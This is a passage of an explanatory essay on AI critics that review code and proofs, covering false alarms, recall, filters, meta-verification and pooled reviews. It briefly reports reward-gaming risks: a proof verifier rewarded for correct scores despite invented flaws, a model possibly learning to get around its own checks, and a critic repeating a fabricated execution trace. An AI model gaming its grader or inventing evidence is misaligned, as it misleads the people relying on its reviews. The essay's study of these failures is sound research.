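| Eager | 2 | −0.5 | 93% | 31% | 75% |
| More sensitive | 3 | 0 | 93% | 7% | 93% |

The first three critics are equally good at telling flawed work from sound work. They are on the same frontier but make different trade-offs between catching flaws and avoiding false alarms. The fourth is on a better frontier because it catches as many flaws as the eager critic and raises as few false alarms as the cautious one.

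Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish these cases. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared two small models on a test of when to use a tool. One rarely used it and the other used it on most items, yet they scored 65% and 64%. The researchers also made models more likely to use the tool by altering their internal activations, without significantly changing their sensitivity. Accuracy rose in models that had been too reluctant and fell in models that had been too eager. The study tested tool use, but the same logic applies to a critic, since encouraging it to object helps only if it was objecting too little.

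*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar shift in models that check other models' work. Five models each reviewed restaurant recommendations for 19 requests. Half of the recommendations were right, and half broke one of the customer's requirements. The reviewers could always see the evidence of the mistake. The researchers varied only the accompanying account of how the recommender had supposedly checked its work.

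| | No account | Detailed account |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 99% | 100% |
| Right recommendations rejected | 39% | 60% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 70% |
| d′ | 2.42 | 2.66 |
| c | −0.94 | −1.59 |

The detailed account made the models more likely to report mistakes, but not noticeably better or worse at telling real mistakes from false ones. Chen and colleagues calculate that this would be worthwhile only if missing a mistake were about 15 times as bad as raising a false alarm. That ratio is sensitive to small changes in the number of misses. Each rate covers about 285 judgments, so the 1.4% miss rate without an account comes from about four misses, compared with roughly 60 extra false alarms.

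In these trials, the customer reviews used as evidence didn't name the restaurant they were about. Adding the name cut false alarms sharply, by 21 to 32 percentage points in the three models most inclined to flag problems when the account was most elaborate. The models still caught nearly every mistake. Better information therefore improved the tradeoff between missed mistakes and false alarms, which changing the criterion for flagging a problem can't do.

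### What the Codex reviewer can look up and run

OpenAI took the same approach with the reviewer in Codex, its coding agent. Most earlier AI reviewers were given only the diff, which lists the lines that a change adds and removes, and perhaps a little surrounding code. The Codex reviewer can read the whole project and run its code. According to OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025), it compares a change with its stated purpose, follows the connections to other parts of the project and runs tests to confirm suspected problems.

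This could reduce both kinds of error. A critic that ran the shop's function on an empty list would find the crash. If it was also going to report a crash when there was only one order, it could run that case, find that it works, and drop the objection. Zeng and colleagues blamed many of PR-Review's false alarms on a failure to consider the surrounding code, so access to the project should help with false alarms like those.

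OpenAI had experienced engineers rate the correctness and importance of comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. With only the diff and a default prompt, GPT-5 made many valuable comments but also raised many false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues report that the same model caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms once it could read the project and run code. Training a model specifically for code review, as OpenAI did with GPT-5-Codex, improved the results further. OpenAI was evaluating its own product, but the comparison is useful because one step changed only what the model could access.

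Trębacz and colleagues also plotted a frontier by varying the reviewer's instructions from "only output the most critical and certain breaking issues" to "share as many findings ...". The broader instructions raised recall and lowered precision. GPT-5.1-Codex had a better frontier than GPT-5, with higher recall and precision. For everyday use, OpenAI chose a setting that gives up some recall to keep the comments reliable.

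The amount of computation the reviewer uses also matters. The researchers gave GPT-5.1-Codex different amounts and tested whether it could find problems that an earlier reviewer had reported and people had confirmed. It found a large share of the serious ones with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code. More computation mostly made its confidence more accurate and reduced false alarms. When computation was scarce, recall fell faster on code written by Codex than on code written by people. The test is limited because nobody had checked whether any new problems the reviewer reported were real.

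### Instructions, cut-offs and limits

Instructions are the simplest way to adjust a critic. OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK* includes a sample prompt with instructions to put severe problems first and avoid nitpicks unless they make the change hard to understand. On GitHub, Codex reports only problems that it labels P0 or P1, its two highest priorities, according to OpenAI's documentation. A team can change what counts by adding guidelines to an instruction file in its project. One of OpenAI's examples makes typos P0, which would suit a team that publishes documentation. A severity cut-off depends on accurate labels, though, and Jin's AI reviewers of safety papers often overstated severity.

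Instructions can also give a critic information it couldn't have known. Srikanth (2026), in *Custom Code Review rules for Codex*, describes a change that renames a message sent between two programs. The code still works, but another OpenAI service listens for the old name and would stop receiving the message. A short rule in the instruction file can alert the reviewer to this problem. In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer found 98% of the violations of such rules with the rules and 58.3% without them.

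A rule like this improves the critic's knowledge, while an instruction to "share as many findings as possible" mostly makes it more likely to object. Srikanth found that broad rules easily created noise and that small sets of specific rules worked better, especially if they also described what was acceptable. The tests included harmless changes that resembled violations, but Srikanth gives no false alarm rate for them, so readers can't weigh the 98% against false alarms.

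A team can also ask the critic how confident it is in each comment and hide those below a cut-off. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) explains that each cut-off acts as a separate criterion. A tester can therefore plot a curve from one set of scored comments.

This works best if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the comments with a score of 70% are right. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) tests the idea on models that rewrite code, by withholding revisions that score below a cut-off. If the scores are well calibrated, the cut-off is roughly the minimum precision of the revisions that remain.

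Some models' confidence scores are useless for spotting wrong rejections. The most suspicious model in the restaurant study, Qwen3-Next-80B, reported an average confidence of 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one. Gemma 3 27B was 15.7 points less confident when it wrongly rejected one, so its scores were of some help.

A critic's scores can also depend on what it is told about the consequences of mistakes. In *When Policies Change Probabilities*, Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) asked four AI reviewers how likely each of 400 proposed bug fixes was to fail. They asked once with approving a bad fix treated as equally as bad as rejecting a good one, and once with it treated as ten times as bad. The evidence was the same both times, so the probabilities should have been too, but they changed by 14 to 17 percentage points on average,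 in no consistent direction.

Much of that was ordinary variation, because the reviewers' answers also changed when the researchers repeated the same question. The costs accounted for only about 2 to 7 points beyond this, and for one reviewer the effect could have been chance. But one detail suggests that the costs interfered. When the prompt stated the threshold for rejecting a fix and a second model had raised no warning, Mistral's reviewer gave exactly that number as its probability in 37 of 80 cases. It never gave that number in the matching cases where the prompt left it out. Kudum and colleagues conclude that it is safer to ask a model only for the probability and have ordinary code apply the costs.

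Finally, a team can limit the length of the critique. OpenAI's Force Sampling Beam Search did this indirectly, by giving credit for each extra comment. A fixed limit is simpler, but work with eight serious flaws needs more comments than work with none. If a reader has time for only three comments, the critic can still use the cost rule to rank possible comments by expected gain, and it should make fewer than three if the others aren't worth checking.

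A critic can make fewer comments without finding fewer bugs. CodeRabbit, a company that sells an AI code reviewer, reports that GPT-5-Codex made about 32% fewer comments than GPT-5 and did slightly better at finding known bugs, at 64% against 60%. This was the company's own test on 25 difficult changes, so the difference in bugs found means little. But the drop in comments without an obvious drop in bugs found suggests that GPT-5-Codex offers a better trade-off between the two and isn't just more cautious.

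### Asking for an explanation

Some instructions change the balance by accident. A team might ask a critic to explain its verdict and suggest a fix, expecting this to make the critic more careful. Jin and Chen tested this in March 2026 on more than 700 short programming tasks from HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. Each task had a correct program and a buggy one. Five models, most of them old, judged every program without running it. In the first version of the test, they gave only a yes-or-no verdict. In the second, they added an explanation, and in the third, they also supplied a fix for any program they rejected.

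These are the results for HumanEval. Each cell gives the rates for the three versions in order.

| Model | Correct programs rejected | Buggy programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% → 59% → 73% | 2.4% → 0% → 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26% → 34% → 36% | 2.4% → 1.2% → 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26% → 23% → 34% | 8.5% → 7.3% → 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% → 87% → 84% | 17.1% → 6.7% → 6.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 36% → 31% → 49% | 6.7% → 14.6% → 4.9% |

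With the longest prompt, every model rejected more correct programs and accepted fewer buggy ones than when it gave only a verdict. The explanation alone had a less consistent effect. Gemini and Mistral rejected slightly fewer correct programs with it, and Mistral accepted twice as many buggy ones.

Llama's rates imply that d′ fell from 0.77 with the shortest prompt to 0.55 with the longest, while c moved from −0.57 to −1.27. With the longest prompt, Llama objected much more readily and was, if anything, slightly worse at telling buggy programs from correct ones.

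On MBPP, GPT-4o accepted 19 buggy programs when it gave only a verdict and almost none with the longest prompt. But the number of correct programs it rejected rose from 184 to 451, or about 14 more for each extra buggy program it caught. That ratio would be higher in ordinary work, where bugs are less common.

GPT-4o's explanations weren't reliable either. It contradicted itself 61 times, and in 93% of those cases it rejected a program and then described it favourably. When it correctly rejected a buggy HumanEval program under the longest prompt, it nearly always described the symptoms correctly but named the right type of bug only 59% of the time. A programmer who trusted a wrong diagnosis might fix the wrong thing, so such a comment saves less time than the cost rule would imply.

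Jin and Chen used only one wording of each prompt, so another wording might have a different effect. The prompts may also have changed how the models interpreted the task, since a request to fix a program suggests that something is wrong with it.

### Testing the proposed fix

Jin and Chen then used the proposed fixes to catch false alarms. When a model rejects a program and suggests a fix, their filter runs both versions on the collection's tests and on extra tests written by GPT-4o.

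- If both versions pass and behave the same way, the fix was unnecessary and the filter overturns the rejection.
- If the original passes and the fix fails, the filter also overturns it.
- If the original fails and the fix passes, the rejection stands.
- If both fail, the filter goes back to the collection's own tests and lets the model judge again, up to twice, with the failed tests in view. If this doesn't settle the matter, the rejection stands.

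Averaged over the five models, the filter removed more than half of the false alarms and let through only a few more buggy programs.

| Collection | Correct programs rejected, before and after | Buggy programs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 54.8% → 16.3% | 3.7% → 4.6% |
| MBPP | 69.0% → 28.9% | 4.4% → 4.5% |
| QuixBugs | 51.0% → 24.0% | 14.5% → 16.5% |

These figures compare the filter with the longest prompt, which had caused many of the false alarms. For GPT-4o, the shortest prompt, which asked only for a verdict, worked nearly as well as the filter. GPT-4o rejected 23% of the correct HumanEval programs and accepted 1.8% of the buggy ones with the filter, compared with 26% and 2.4% with the shortest prompt alone. The filter helped the other four models more. Claude, for example, rejected 9% of correct programs with the filter and 26% when it gave only a verdict,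 though it accepted slightly more buggy programs with the filter.

The filter also had an advantage that reviewers rarely have, because the collections included tests meant to establish that the correct programs were correct. A project with equally thorough tests would normally run them before code review, so the filter would add less. The remaining false alarms presumably came mostly from GPT-4o's extra tests, which could check for behavior that wasn't part of the task. If the tests aren't thorough, as in QuixBugs, a buggy program can pass them and the filter may overturn a correct rejection.

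### When more false alarms are acceptable

OpenAI uses a different balance when a critic is used to train a model. Automated checks grade the code the model writes, and the model learns to write code that gets better grades. Trębacz and colleagues think these checks should catch as many mistakes as possible, even if they are over-sensitive. Nobody has to read the objections, so checking takes almost no effort and no programmer loses trust. The checks can also use extra information about the task. A reviewer that works with people often has to guess what the programmer intended, and should be slower to say something is wrong.

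False alarms in training still do some harm, because a model will learn to avoid a harmless habit if the grader flags it every time. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model trained too heavily on such a grader's feedback could become overcautious or develop a stilted style, so they treat the grader and the reviewer as separate tools. The same model writes and reviews code for Codex, so they also watch for signs that it is learning to get around its own checks, although they can measure this only indirectly.

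High recall can also make sense outside training. Augment Code, which sells AI coding tools, argues that companies favour precision because people have to read every comment. If another AI agent reads the comments first, a false alarm does less harm, but a missed bug still reaches users. The cost rule partly supports this. If an automated check counts as half a minute and a false alarm does no further harm, the threshold for the 60-minute bug drops from 21% to 0.8%. But the agent must be good at recognising real flaws, because any it dismisses will still reach users.

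The threshold is lower for catastrophic flaws, even when people do the checking. Jin and Chen suggest using strict prompts where letting a bug through would be unacceptable. If catching a flaw would save 100 hours, and checking and false alarms take as much time as before, the threshold is 0.25%, so a critic should report a suspicion with a 1 in 400 chance of being right. But a person who had to read hundreds of false alarms for each real flaw would probably stop reading carefully and might miss the real one.

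A weak critic stops being useful when the penalty for wrong approvals is high enough. Kudum and colleagues built a system that combined each reviewer's probability with a second model's and applied the penalties for errors in code. With equal penalties for approving a bad fix and rejecting a good one, it approved 58% to 68% of the proposed fixes and did better than rejecting them all. When the penalty for approving a bad fix was ten times as high, it approved none. That policy had the lowest penalty given how uncertain the system's probabilities were, but it would leave a person to review every fix without the system's help.

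A team can choose a different balance for different parts of its code. Codex users can request a review that looks specifically for security holes, so the team could ask for every suspicion about its payment code and only the most certain objections to the rest.

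## Removing false objections without losing real ones

A team can let a critic raise many objections, then have each one checked before anyone reads it, instead of making the critic more cautious. This helps if the check is better than the critic at telling real problems from invented ones. But the check makes mistakes too, and if it deletes a valid objection, nobody finds out.

### What a filter deletes

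Suppose a critic makes 40 comments, of which 10 report real flaws and 30 are false. A filter keeps 9 of each. Precision rises from 25% to 50%, but the filter discards one real flaw. Here is how that filter compares with two others.

| Filter | Real comments kept | False comments kept | Precision | Real flaws deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 30 | 25% | 0 |
| The filter above | 9 | 9 | 50% | 1 |
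| A harsher filter | 4 | 1 | 80% | 6 |
| Deleting half at random | 5 | 15 | 25% | 5 |

The harsher filter has the highest precision of the four, although it throws away most of what the critic found. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) argues that precision therefore means little unless the tester also reports how many of the deleted comments were right. Kwon traces this idea to work from 1970 on the trade-off between making errors and declining to answer. It is easy to forget when comments are filtered, because the published error rate covers only those that remain.

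Kwon proposes reopening and auditing everything the filter dropped before counting a review as complete. In Kwon's small test on eight programs with planted bugs, three versions of a review system made 498 comments. A checking stage removed eight of them without losing any detection of a planted bug. This is reassuring about the planted bugs, but the stage removed so few comments that there was little chance of losing a valid one.

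Whether a filter is worth using also depends on the critic. The filter in the example keeps 90% of real comments and 30% of false ones. Under the invented figures used earlier for the 60-minute bug, each real comment saves 55 minutes after subtracting checking time, and each false one wastes 15. Deleting 21 false comments saves 315 minutes and deleting one real comment loses 55, so the filter saves the team 260 minutes overall. If a better critic makes 30 real comments and 10 false ones, the same filter raises precision from 75% to 90%, but it deletes three real comments to remove seven false ones, and the team loses 60 minutes overall.

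### How a correct score can hide invented problems

The most detailed account of training such a check comes from mathematics. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe a critic for proofs, which they call a verifier, built at the Chinese company DeepSeek. It reads a problem and a proof, lists any problems with the proof and gives it one of three scores:

- 1 if the proof is complete and rigorous.
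- 0.5 if the overall logic is sound but there are minor errors or omitted details.
- 0 if there is a fatal error or a critical gap.

The verifier works without a reference solution. To train it, the researchers collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs and asked mathematicians to score a random sample of them. They then trained the verifier by reinforcement learning, with this reward:

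reward = format × score

The format part is 1 if the analysis follows the required layout and 0 otherwise. The score part is 1 minus the difference between the verifier's score and the mathematician's, so an error of one level gives 0.5.

This reward does not depend on whether the listed problems exist. Suppose a proof fails at its third step and the mathematician gives it 0. A verifier that gives it 0 because of an imaginary mistake in the first step still earns the full reward. Tests that score only a critic's verdict have the same weakness, but here it affects what the model learns.

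The researchers' solution was meta-verification, a second check that asks whether the reported problems really exist and whether they justify the score. Mathematicians graded a set of the verifier's analyses on these questions, again with 0, 0.5 or 1, and the researchers trained another model, the meta-verifier, to predict the grades. They then continued training the verifier with a third factor in its reward:

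R = format × score × meta

Here is the effect on four analyses of a proof that deserves a score of 0. The meta-verifier grades are invented for this example, and all four analyses follow the required layout.

| The verifier's analysis | Score | Meta | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 0 and names the real gap | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gives 0 and names the real gap and an invented one | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
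| Gives 0 and names only an invented gap | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gives 0.5 and treats the real gap as minor | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Because the factors multiply, a correct score can't make up for an analysis that is entirely invented. The new reward does less to discourage missed flaws, because both of the meta-verifier's questions concern the problems an analysis reports. A verifier that names one fatal gap and overlooks two others could still earn the full reward.

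### Who measured the improvement

With the new reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs held back from training. The verifier scored the proofs as accurately as before.

The meta-verifier, not a person, graded the quality of those analyses, and it had also supplied the reward during training. Training a model against a grader tends to raise the model's grades even where the grader is wrong, so some of the gain may not be real. An average grade of 0.96 also doesn't mean that 4% of the reported problems were invented, because one analysis can report several problems and a grade of 0.5 can reflect different faults.

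Because mathematicians had supplied the correct scores, the steady scoring accuracy suggests that discouraging invented problems didn't make the verifier worse at recognising bad proofs. But scoring accuracy doesn't measure whether the verifier began to leave out some of the flaws in a bad proof.

The researchers used the verifier to train a model that writes proofs, and the final model could both write and check them. Mathematicians assessed its best proofs and found complete solutions to five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and 11 of the 12 from the 2024 Putnam competition, an American contest for undergraduates. The proofs for the fully solved problems had passed all 64 of the model's own checks. So the checks missed few serious flaws in those proofs, but these results don't show much about how often the checks wrongly flag a sound proof.

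The researchers used meta-verification on self-criticism too. They had noticed that a model asked to write and assess a proof in one go tends to call it correct, even when the separate verifier easily finds flaws. They therefore rewarded the model for both parts:

reward = format × (0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment)

The self-assessment part is again the score term multiplied by the meta term. A model that writes a worthless proof receives 0.24 if it correctly explains what is wrong with the proof, and nothing if it claims the proof is perfect.

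### Labelling proofs automatically

As the proofs improved, their flaws became harder for people to find. Shao and colleagues wanted to label new proofs without mathematicians, so they combined many attempts at finding flaws with many checks of the results:

1. Have the verifier write n separate analyses of the proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a problem, run the meta-verification m times. The analysis counts as valid if most of the m checks confirm it.
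3. Look at the analyses that gave the lowest score. If at least k of them are valid, the proof gets that score.
4. If no reported problem in any analysis survives checking, the proof gets a 1.
5. In any other case, discard the proof or send it to a mathematician.

Suppose n is 8, m is 5 and k is 2. Five analyses give the proof 1, one gives it 0.5 and two give it 0. If at least three of the five checks confirm each of the two analyses that gave 0, the label is 0. If the checks confirm only one of those two, the proof is sent to a mathematician or dropped from the training data. If they confirm none of the three analyses that scored the proof below 1, the label is 1.

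The procedure relies on the fact that checking a reported problem is easier than finding one. Two analyses out of eight can decide the result, so a correct minority can prevail. The procedure entirely replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training, and the researchers say quality checks showed good agreement with experts.

The method is least reliable when it labels a proof 1 (correct), because the checks can only confirm flaws that some analysis has raised. If each analysis has an independent 20% chance of finding a proof's only flaw, 16 analyses will all miss it 2.8% of the time. If the chance is 5%, that rises to 44%. The flawed proof then enters the training data as a correct one, and the verifier learns to accept that kind of flaw.

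### Dropping only what the code contradicts

*OpenCodeReview* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) uses a more limited check for code. Its reviewer, developed by Alibaba and two universities, assigns each changed file an agent that can read other files and search the project. In a final pass, the same model receives only the file's changed lines and the agent's comments, and it deletes a comment only if those lines contradict it.

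The checker in the final pass sees less than the critic did. Li and colleagues argue that a model that rereads its own work with the same information tends to confirm its earlier conclusions. The checker has to leave alone any claim about code it hasn't seen, because it can't judge it. It can't add or rewrite comments, and if its answer is unreadable, the system keeps all the comments.

On the shop's averaging function, the pass should delete the comment that the loop runs past the end of the list, because the line that sets up the loop shows that it doesn't. It would keep an invented claim that another file calls the function with the wrong kind of data. It would also keep the suggestion to rename `total`, since nothing in the code contradicts a matter of taste. The pass therefore filters out one kind of hallucinated problem and does little about nitpicks.

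The researchers compared the whole system with the review command in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on 200 real code changes. The answer key contained 1,505 comments that engineers had verified. As in many such tests, a comment that matched nothing in the key counted as false.

| Model | Precision, OpenCodeReview | Precision, Claude Code | Recall, OpenCodeReview | Recall, Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
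| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.9% | 7.2% | 20.0% | 28.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.8% | 15.9% | 11.7% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 25.2% | 8.2% | 18.3% | 23.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 30.6% | 8.3% | 12.7% | 16.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | 28.9% | 8.4% | 15.7% | 20.8% |

OpenCodeReview had much higher precision than Claude Code with every model, but lower recall. With Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code matched 134 more comments in the key but made about 4,960 more comments that matched nothing, or 37 for each extra match. Few teams would want to read that many, even if some of them pointed out real flaws missing from the key.

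The researchers credit the final pass with much of this precision and say it preserves recall. They didn't run the system without the pass, so their results can't establish either claim. OpenCodeReview also differs from Claude Code in how it selects files, what instructions it gives and which tools its agents can use, and any of these differences could have reduced false comments. Several of the researchers also helped create the test.

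A direct test would run the same reviews with and without the filter and count the real findings among the deleted comments. Kwon points out that the software makes this difficult because it keeps no list or count of the comments it removes. According to Kwon, the filter's instructions warn the model that deleting a correct comment is the worse mistake, since nobody will learn that it existed. But that warning doesn't show how many real findings the filter deleted.

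### A critic without a history

A checker can also see too much of the earlier discussion. *ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for unsolved mathematical problems in which one copy of GPT-5.5 Pro writes a proof and another criticises it. The critic remembers earlier rounds, which helps it see whether the writer has dealt with its objections, but the system resets that memory every three rounds. If the critic accepts a proof, a fresh critic without that memory must also accept it before the system returns the problem as solved.

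The researchers entered the system in the second round of FirstProof, a challenge with ten research problems with unpublished solutions. On the tenth problem, the critic with a memory accepted seven successive versions of the proof, and the fresh critic rejected all seven. The human referees agreed with the fresh critic that the proof was incomplete. Both critics were the same model and differed in the conversation they had seen. Because all seven were versions of one proof, they are closer to one good example than to seven separate successes.

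The critics also made both kinds of mistake. On the third problem, the critic rejected the proof at every stage, but it still went to referees, who found it correct apart from minor revisions. A team that sent referees only the proofs the critic approved would have discarded a correct solution to a research problem.

On the eighth problem, a critic accepted a proof that relied on a technical claim its references didn't support. Schmitt and colleagues later gave the submission to GPT-5.5 Pro again. It partly identified the weak point but underestimated how serious it was, calling for only minor revisions. Once given the human solution, it identified the missing piece as substantial. A filter that checks only whether a problem exists would not correct that underestimate.

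The system cost about $350 per problem and solved six of the nine problems the researchers analysed, while asking GPT-5.5 Pro once cost $12 per problem and solved four. The researchers left out the sixth problem in the set because technical failures had kept the system from submitting an answer. The difference reflects the whole system, including outside advice and a separate agent for calculations, so it doesn't measure the effect of the fresh critic alone.

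### Requiring evidence with each objection

Objections are easier to check if the critic has to supply evidence for them. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) requires every objection to come with a "witness", which is evidence that a judge can examine without understanding the whole answer, such as a counterexample, a failing test or an algebraic mistake in a particular line.

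A critic could support its claim that the shop's function crashes by supplying an empty list, which anyone can run the function on. It would have no such example for its claim that the loop runs past the end, because no list of orders makes that happen.

Marro and colleagues use this rule to compare models in mathematics when nobody has a trusted answer key. Eight models wrote 352 questions and tried to answer one another's. A critic could make three kinds of claim:

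- The answer is wrong.
- The question is flawed, for example because two readings of it give different answers.
- The answer is too obscure to check, because it leaves out an important step or definition.

The critic and the answer's author could then argue for up to five turns each. The models not involved in the dispute voted, and if they weren't unanimous, a person with a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science decided. One confirmed material error was enough for the critic to win, while purely stylistic complaints didn't count. Because a critic could exploit this rule by listing dozens of weak claims, the researchers made too many claims a reason to reject a critique, though no critic tried this in practice.

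The critics' objections seem to have been fairly reliable, though a model judged them, as in the DeepSeek study. GPT-5.4, which the researchers used as a stand-in for the truth, agreed with 88% to 96% of critiques, depending on the critic.

There was also a check for missed flaws. If two answers to the same question contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, so if both survived, the critics missed something. GPT-5.4 judged that the answers contradicted each other in 160 of the 3,779 surviving pairs (4.2%), and in at most 0.4% of pairs from the strongest models. The true number of missed errors could be higher, because two answers can agree and both be wrong.

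Statistical tests can also provide evidence for an objection. In *CriticAL* (2024), an early system for criticising scientific models, a language model proposes a number to calculate from the data that could reveal a suspected weakness. The system then tests whether that number differs between the real data and the scientific model's predictions by more than chance would explain. Suppose the critic suspects that a model of the shop's sales ignores weekends. It measures the gap between weekend and weekday sales in the real records and in 1,000 sets of records simulated from the model. If only three simulations show a gap as large as the real one, the objection has strong support.

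Such a test can still produce false alarms and nitpicks. If a critic tests 20 unrelated objections to a perfect model and accepts any whose result had less than a 5% probability of arising by chance, it has a 64% chance of accepting at least one. With enough data, a difference too small to matter can also pass the test.

Requiring evidence also leads to missed flaws, because some real problems have no short proof. A reviewer may rightly say that a paper's question isn't important, or that a philosophical argument relies on a weak analogy, without being able to point to a failing case. Marro and colleagues recommend their method only for subjects where errors usually leave this kind of evidence.

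### Evidence that nobody checks

Evidence helps only if someone examines it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model attempted each of 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with the answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The judges could see the programs but not run them.

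In one case, a program for a tournament problem was correct and passed all ten of its tests. The critic claimed that it returned −1 instead of 3 on the first example, and supported this with a trace, a step-by-step account of the program's values as it runs. But the critic had left out a line that lowers a counter at the end of each pass through the loop. With that line included, the program returns 3. When the program's author pointed this out, the critic repeated the same trace.

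An invented trace like this looks like strong evidence because it gives specific values, uses the program's variable names and ends in a clear mismatch. A judge who doesn't run the program can find the mistake only by repeating the whole calculation and noticing a step that isn't there. Elasky and colleagues describe the trace as plausible to such a judge, though they don't report that it changed the verdict. Running the program on the example would settle the question at once, which is why it is useful that OpenAI gave its Codex reviewer access to tests.

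The critics rejected correct programs in 3.0% to 10.7% of their decisions on code, which amounts to between 4% and 16% of the correct programs. On the puzzles, they rejected correct answers in 0.8% to 1.7% of decisions. The critics more often made the opposite mistake of approving a wrong answer.

The effect of adding a critic depended on the judge. In three of the five model pairings, the judges usually did their own checking, and a critic made their verdicts more accurate. They accepted fewer wrong answers and rejected about as many correct ones as before. In the other two pairings, the critic made no clear difference. In one of these, which used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B, the judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Claude Opus classified the judges' behaviour and no person checked its work, but the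 drop is too large to be explained by minor classification errors.

A judge that doesn't check can also dismiss a real flaw. In another case from the same pairing, the critic pointed out that a program fails when its input is 0. The judge wrongly replied that the code had a special case for 0 and approved the program with 99% confidence.

Letting the author answer the critic didn't solve the problem either. In the three pairings where the critic helped, judges who saw only the critic's opening statement agreed with judges who saw the full debate on 94% to 99% of verdicts. A team that wants to remove false objections would probably gain more by running the code than by adding another round of debate.

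### Pooling several reviews

A critic gives different comments each time it runs, so a team can also run it several times and combine the reviews. The team can take a union, which keeps every objection that appears in any review, or a vote, which keeps only those that appear in enough of them.

Suppose a program has 10 real flaws and there are 30 false objections the critic might raise. Each review has an independent 40% chance of naming each flaw and a 10% chance of raising each false objection. The table shows the average results.

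| Rule | Real flaws reported | False objections | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 4.0 | 3.0 | 57% |
| Any of five reviews (union) | 9.2 | 12.3 | 43% |
| At least two of five | 6.6 | 2.4 | 73% |
| At least three of five (majority) | 3.2 | 0.3 | 92% |

Keeping every objection raised in any of five reviews finds more than twice as many flaws as one review but lowers precision. Keeping only those raised in a majority of reviews gives excellent precision but finds fewer flaws than a single review, because most reviews miss any given flaw. Requiring an objection to appear in at least two reviews finds more flaws than a single review, with higher precision. The best rule depends on how often the critic finds the flaws that matter. If it finds a subtle flaw only 5% of the time, even a rule requiring two reviews out of five will nearly always exclude that flaw.

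There is little good evidence about which rule works best for real critiques. Kwon mentions that requiring agreement between models from two different families lowered the error rate but cut the findings from eight to six. Kwon calls this single observation an anecdote.

Kwon's main experiment tested adding a second pass, in which the critics could drop comments as well as add them. Two versions of the system each reviewed eight programs three times. The first version found the planted bug in 15 of 24 reviews after one pass and in 18 after two, while the second went from 20 to 22. Neither lost a bug it had already found, but all five gains came from the same program. The second pass also added 32 comments for the first version and 56 for the second, though Kwon's automatic scorer judged almost none of them false.

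These results also show that a small test can easily mislead. Three sets of first passes used identical prompts and found the bug in 14, 15 and 20 of 24 reviews, so chance alone produced a larger difference than the second pass did. In another comparison, two passes found the bug in 22 reviews and one pass found it in 14. Counting all 24 reviews as independent gave p = 0.017, but the three reviews of each program tend to succeed or fail together. When Kwon treated the eight programs as the independent units instead, p rose to 0.0625, above the usual limit of 0.05 for statistical significance.

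To measure the quality of proofs, Shao and colleagues took a majority vote of 8 or 32 analyses. In their most intensive search for solutions, a proof had to pass all 64 checks, so a single objection kept the search going. If the checks were independent, a flaw that each check had a 5% chance of detecting would escape all 64 only 4% of the time. But a sound proof that each check had a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting would also pass only 4% of the time. A rule this strict works only when false alarms on sound proofs are very rare, or when the system can keep rewriting a proof until it passes every check.

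Voting and repeated reviews don't help when all the reviews share a misunderstanding. Of the 21 ProofCouncil solutions to other open problems that researchers assessed, two correctly solved easier problems than the ones the researchers had asked about. Schmitt and colleagues note that the critic reads a problem the same way as the author, so it is unlikely to catch such a mistake.

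## How people judge the balance

An answer key can show which flaws a critic caught, but evaluators have to ask readers whether its comments were clear and worth the time they took to read. Readers' answers are weaker evidence of whether the critic was right, because readers will count a hallucinated problem as a good catch if they believe it, and they can't mark the critic down for missing a flaw they don't know about.

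People can rate feedback highly even when it is wrong or incomplete. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) describes a study by Balse and colleagues in which teaching assistants ranked explanations of students' mistakes without knowing who or what had written them. The model's explanations had an average rank of 2.48, almost level with 2.45 for the best human's. But 15 of the model's 30 explanations contained at least one incorrect statement, and 10 missed at least one error.

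### The AAAI-26 survey

Biswas and colleagues collected a much larger set of opinions at the AAAI-26 conference, where their system wrote one review for each of 22,977 papers. Each AI review was clearly labeled, gave no score or recommendation, and appeared alongside at least two human reviews. Authors and committee members could fill in a questionnaire about any review they had received or read. They submitted 5,834 responses, 2,009 about AI reviews and 3,825 about human ones.

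In the questionnaire, people rated statements such as "This review overemphasized minor issues" from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). These were the main differences between the average ratings.

| Statement about the review | AI average minus human average |
|---|---|
| It accurately identified technical errors | +0.67 |
| It raised points I had not considered | +0.61 |
| It gave useful suggestions for the presentation | +0.54 |
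| It gave useful suggestions for the research design | +0.49 |
| It was thorough | +0.48 |
| It overemphasised minor issues | +0.38 |
| It made technical errors of its own | +0.22 |
| It made wrong or unhelpful suggestions | +0.11 |

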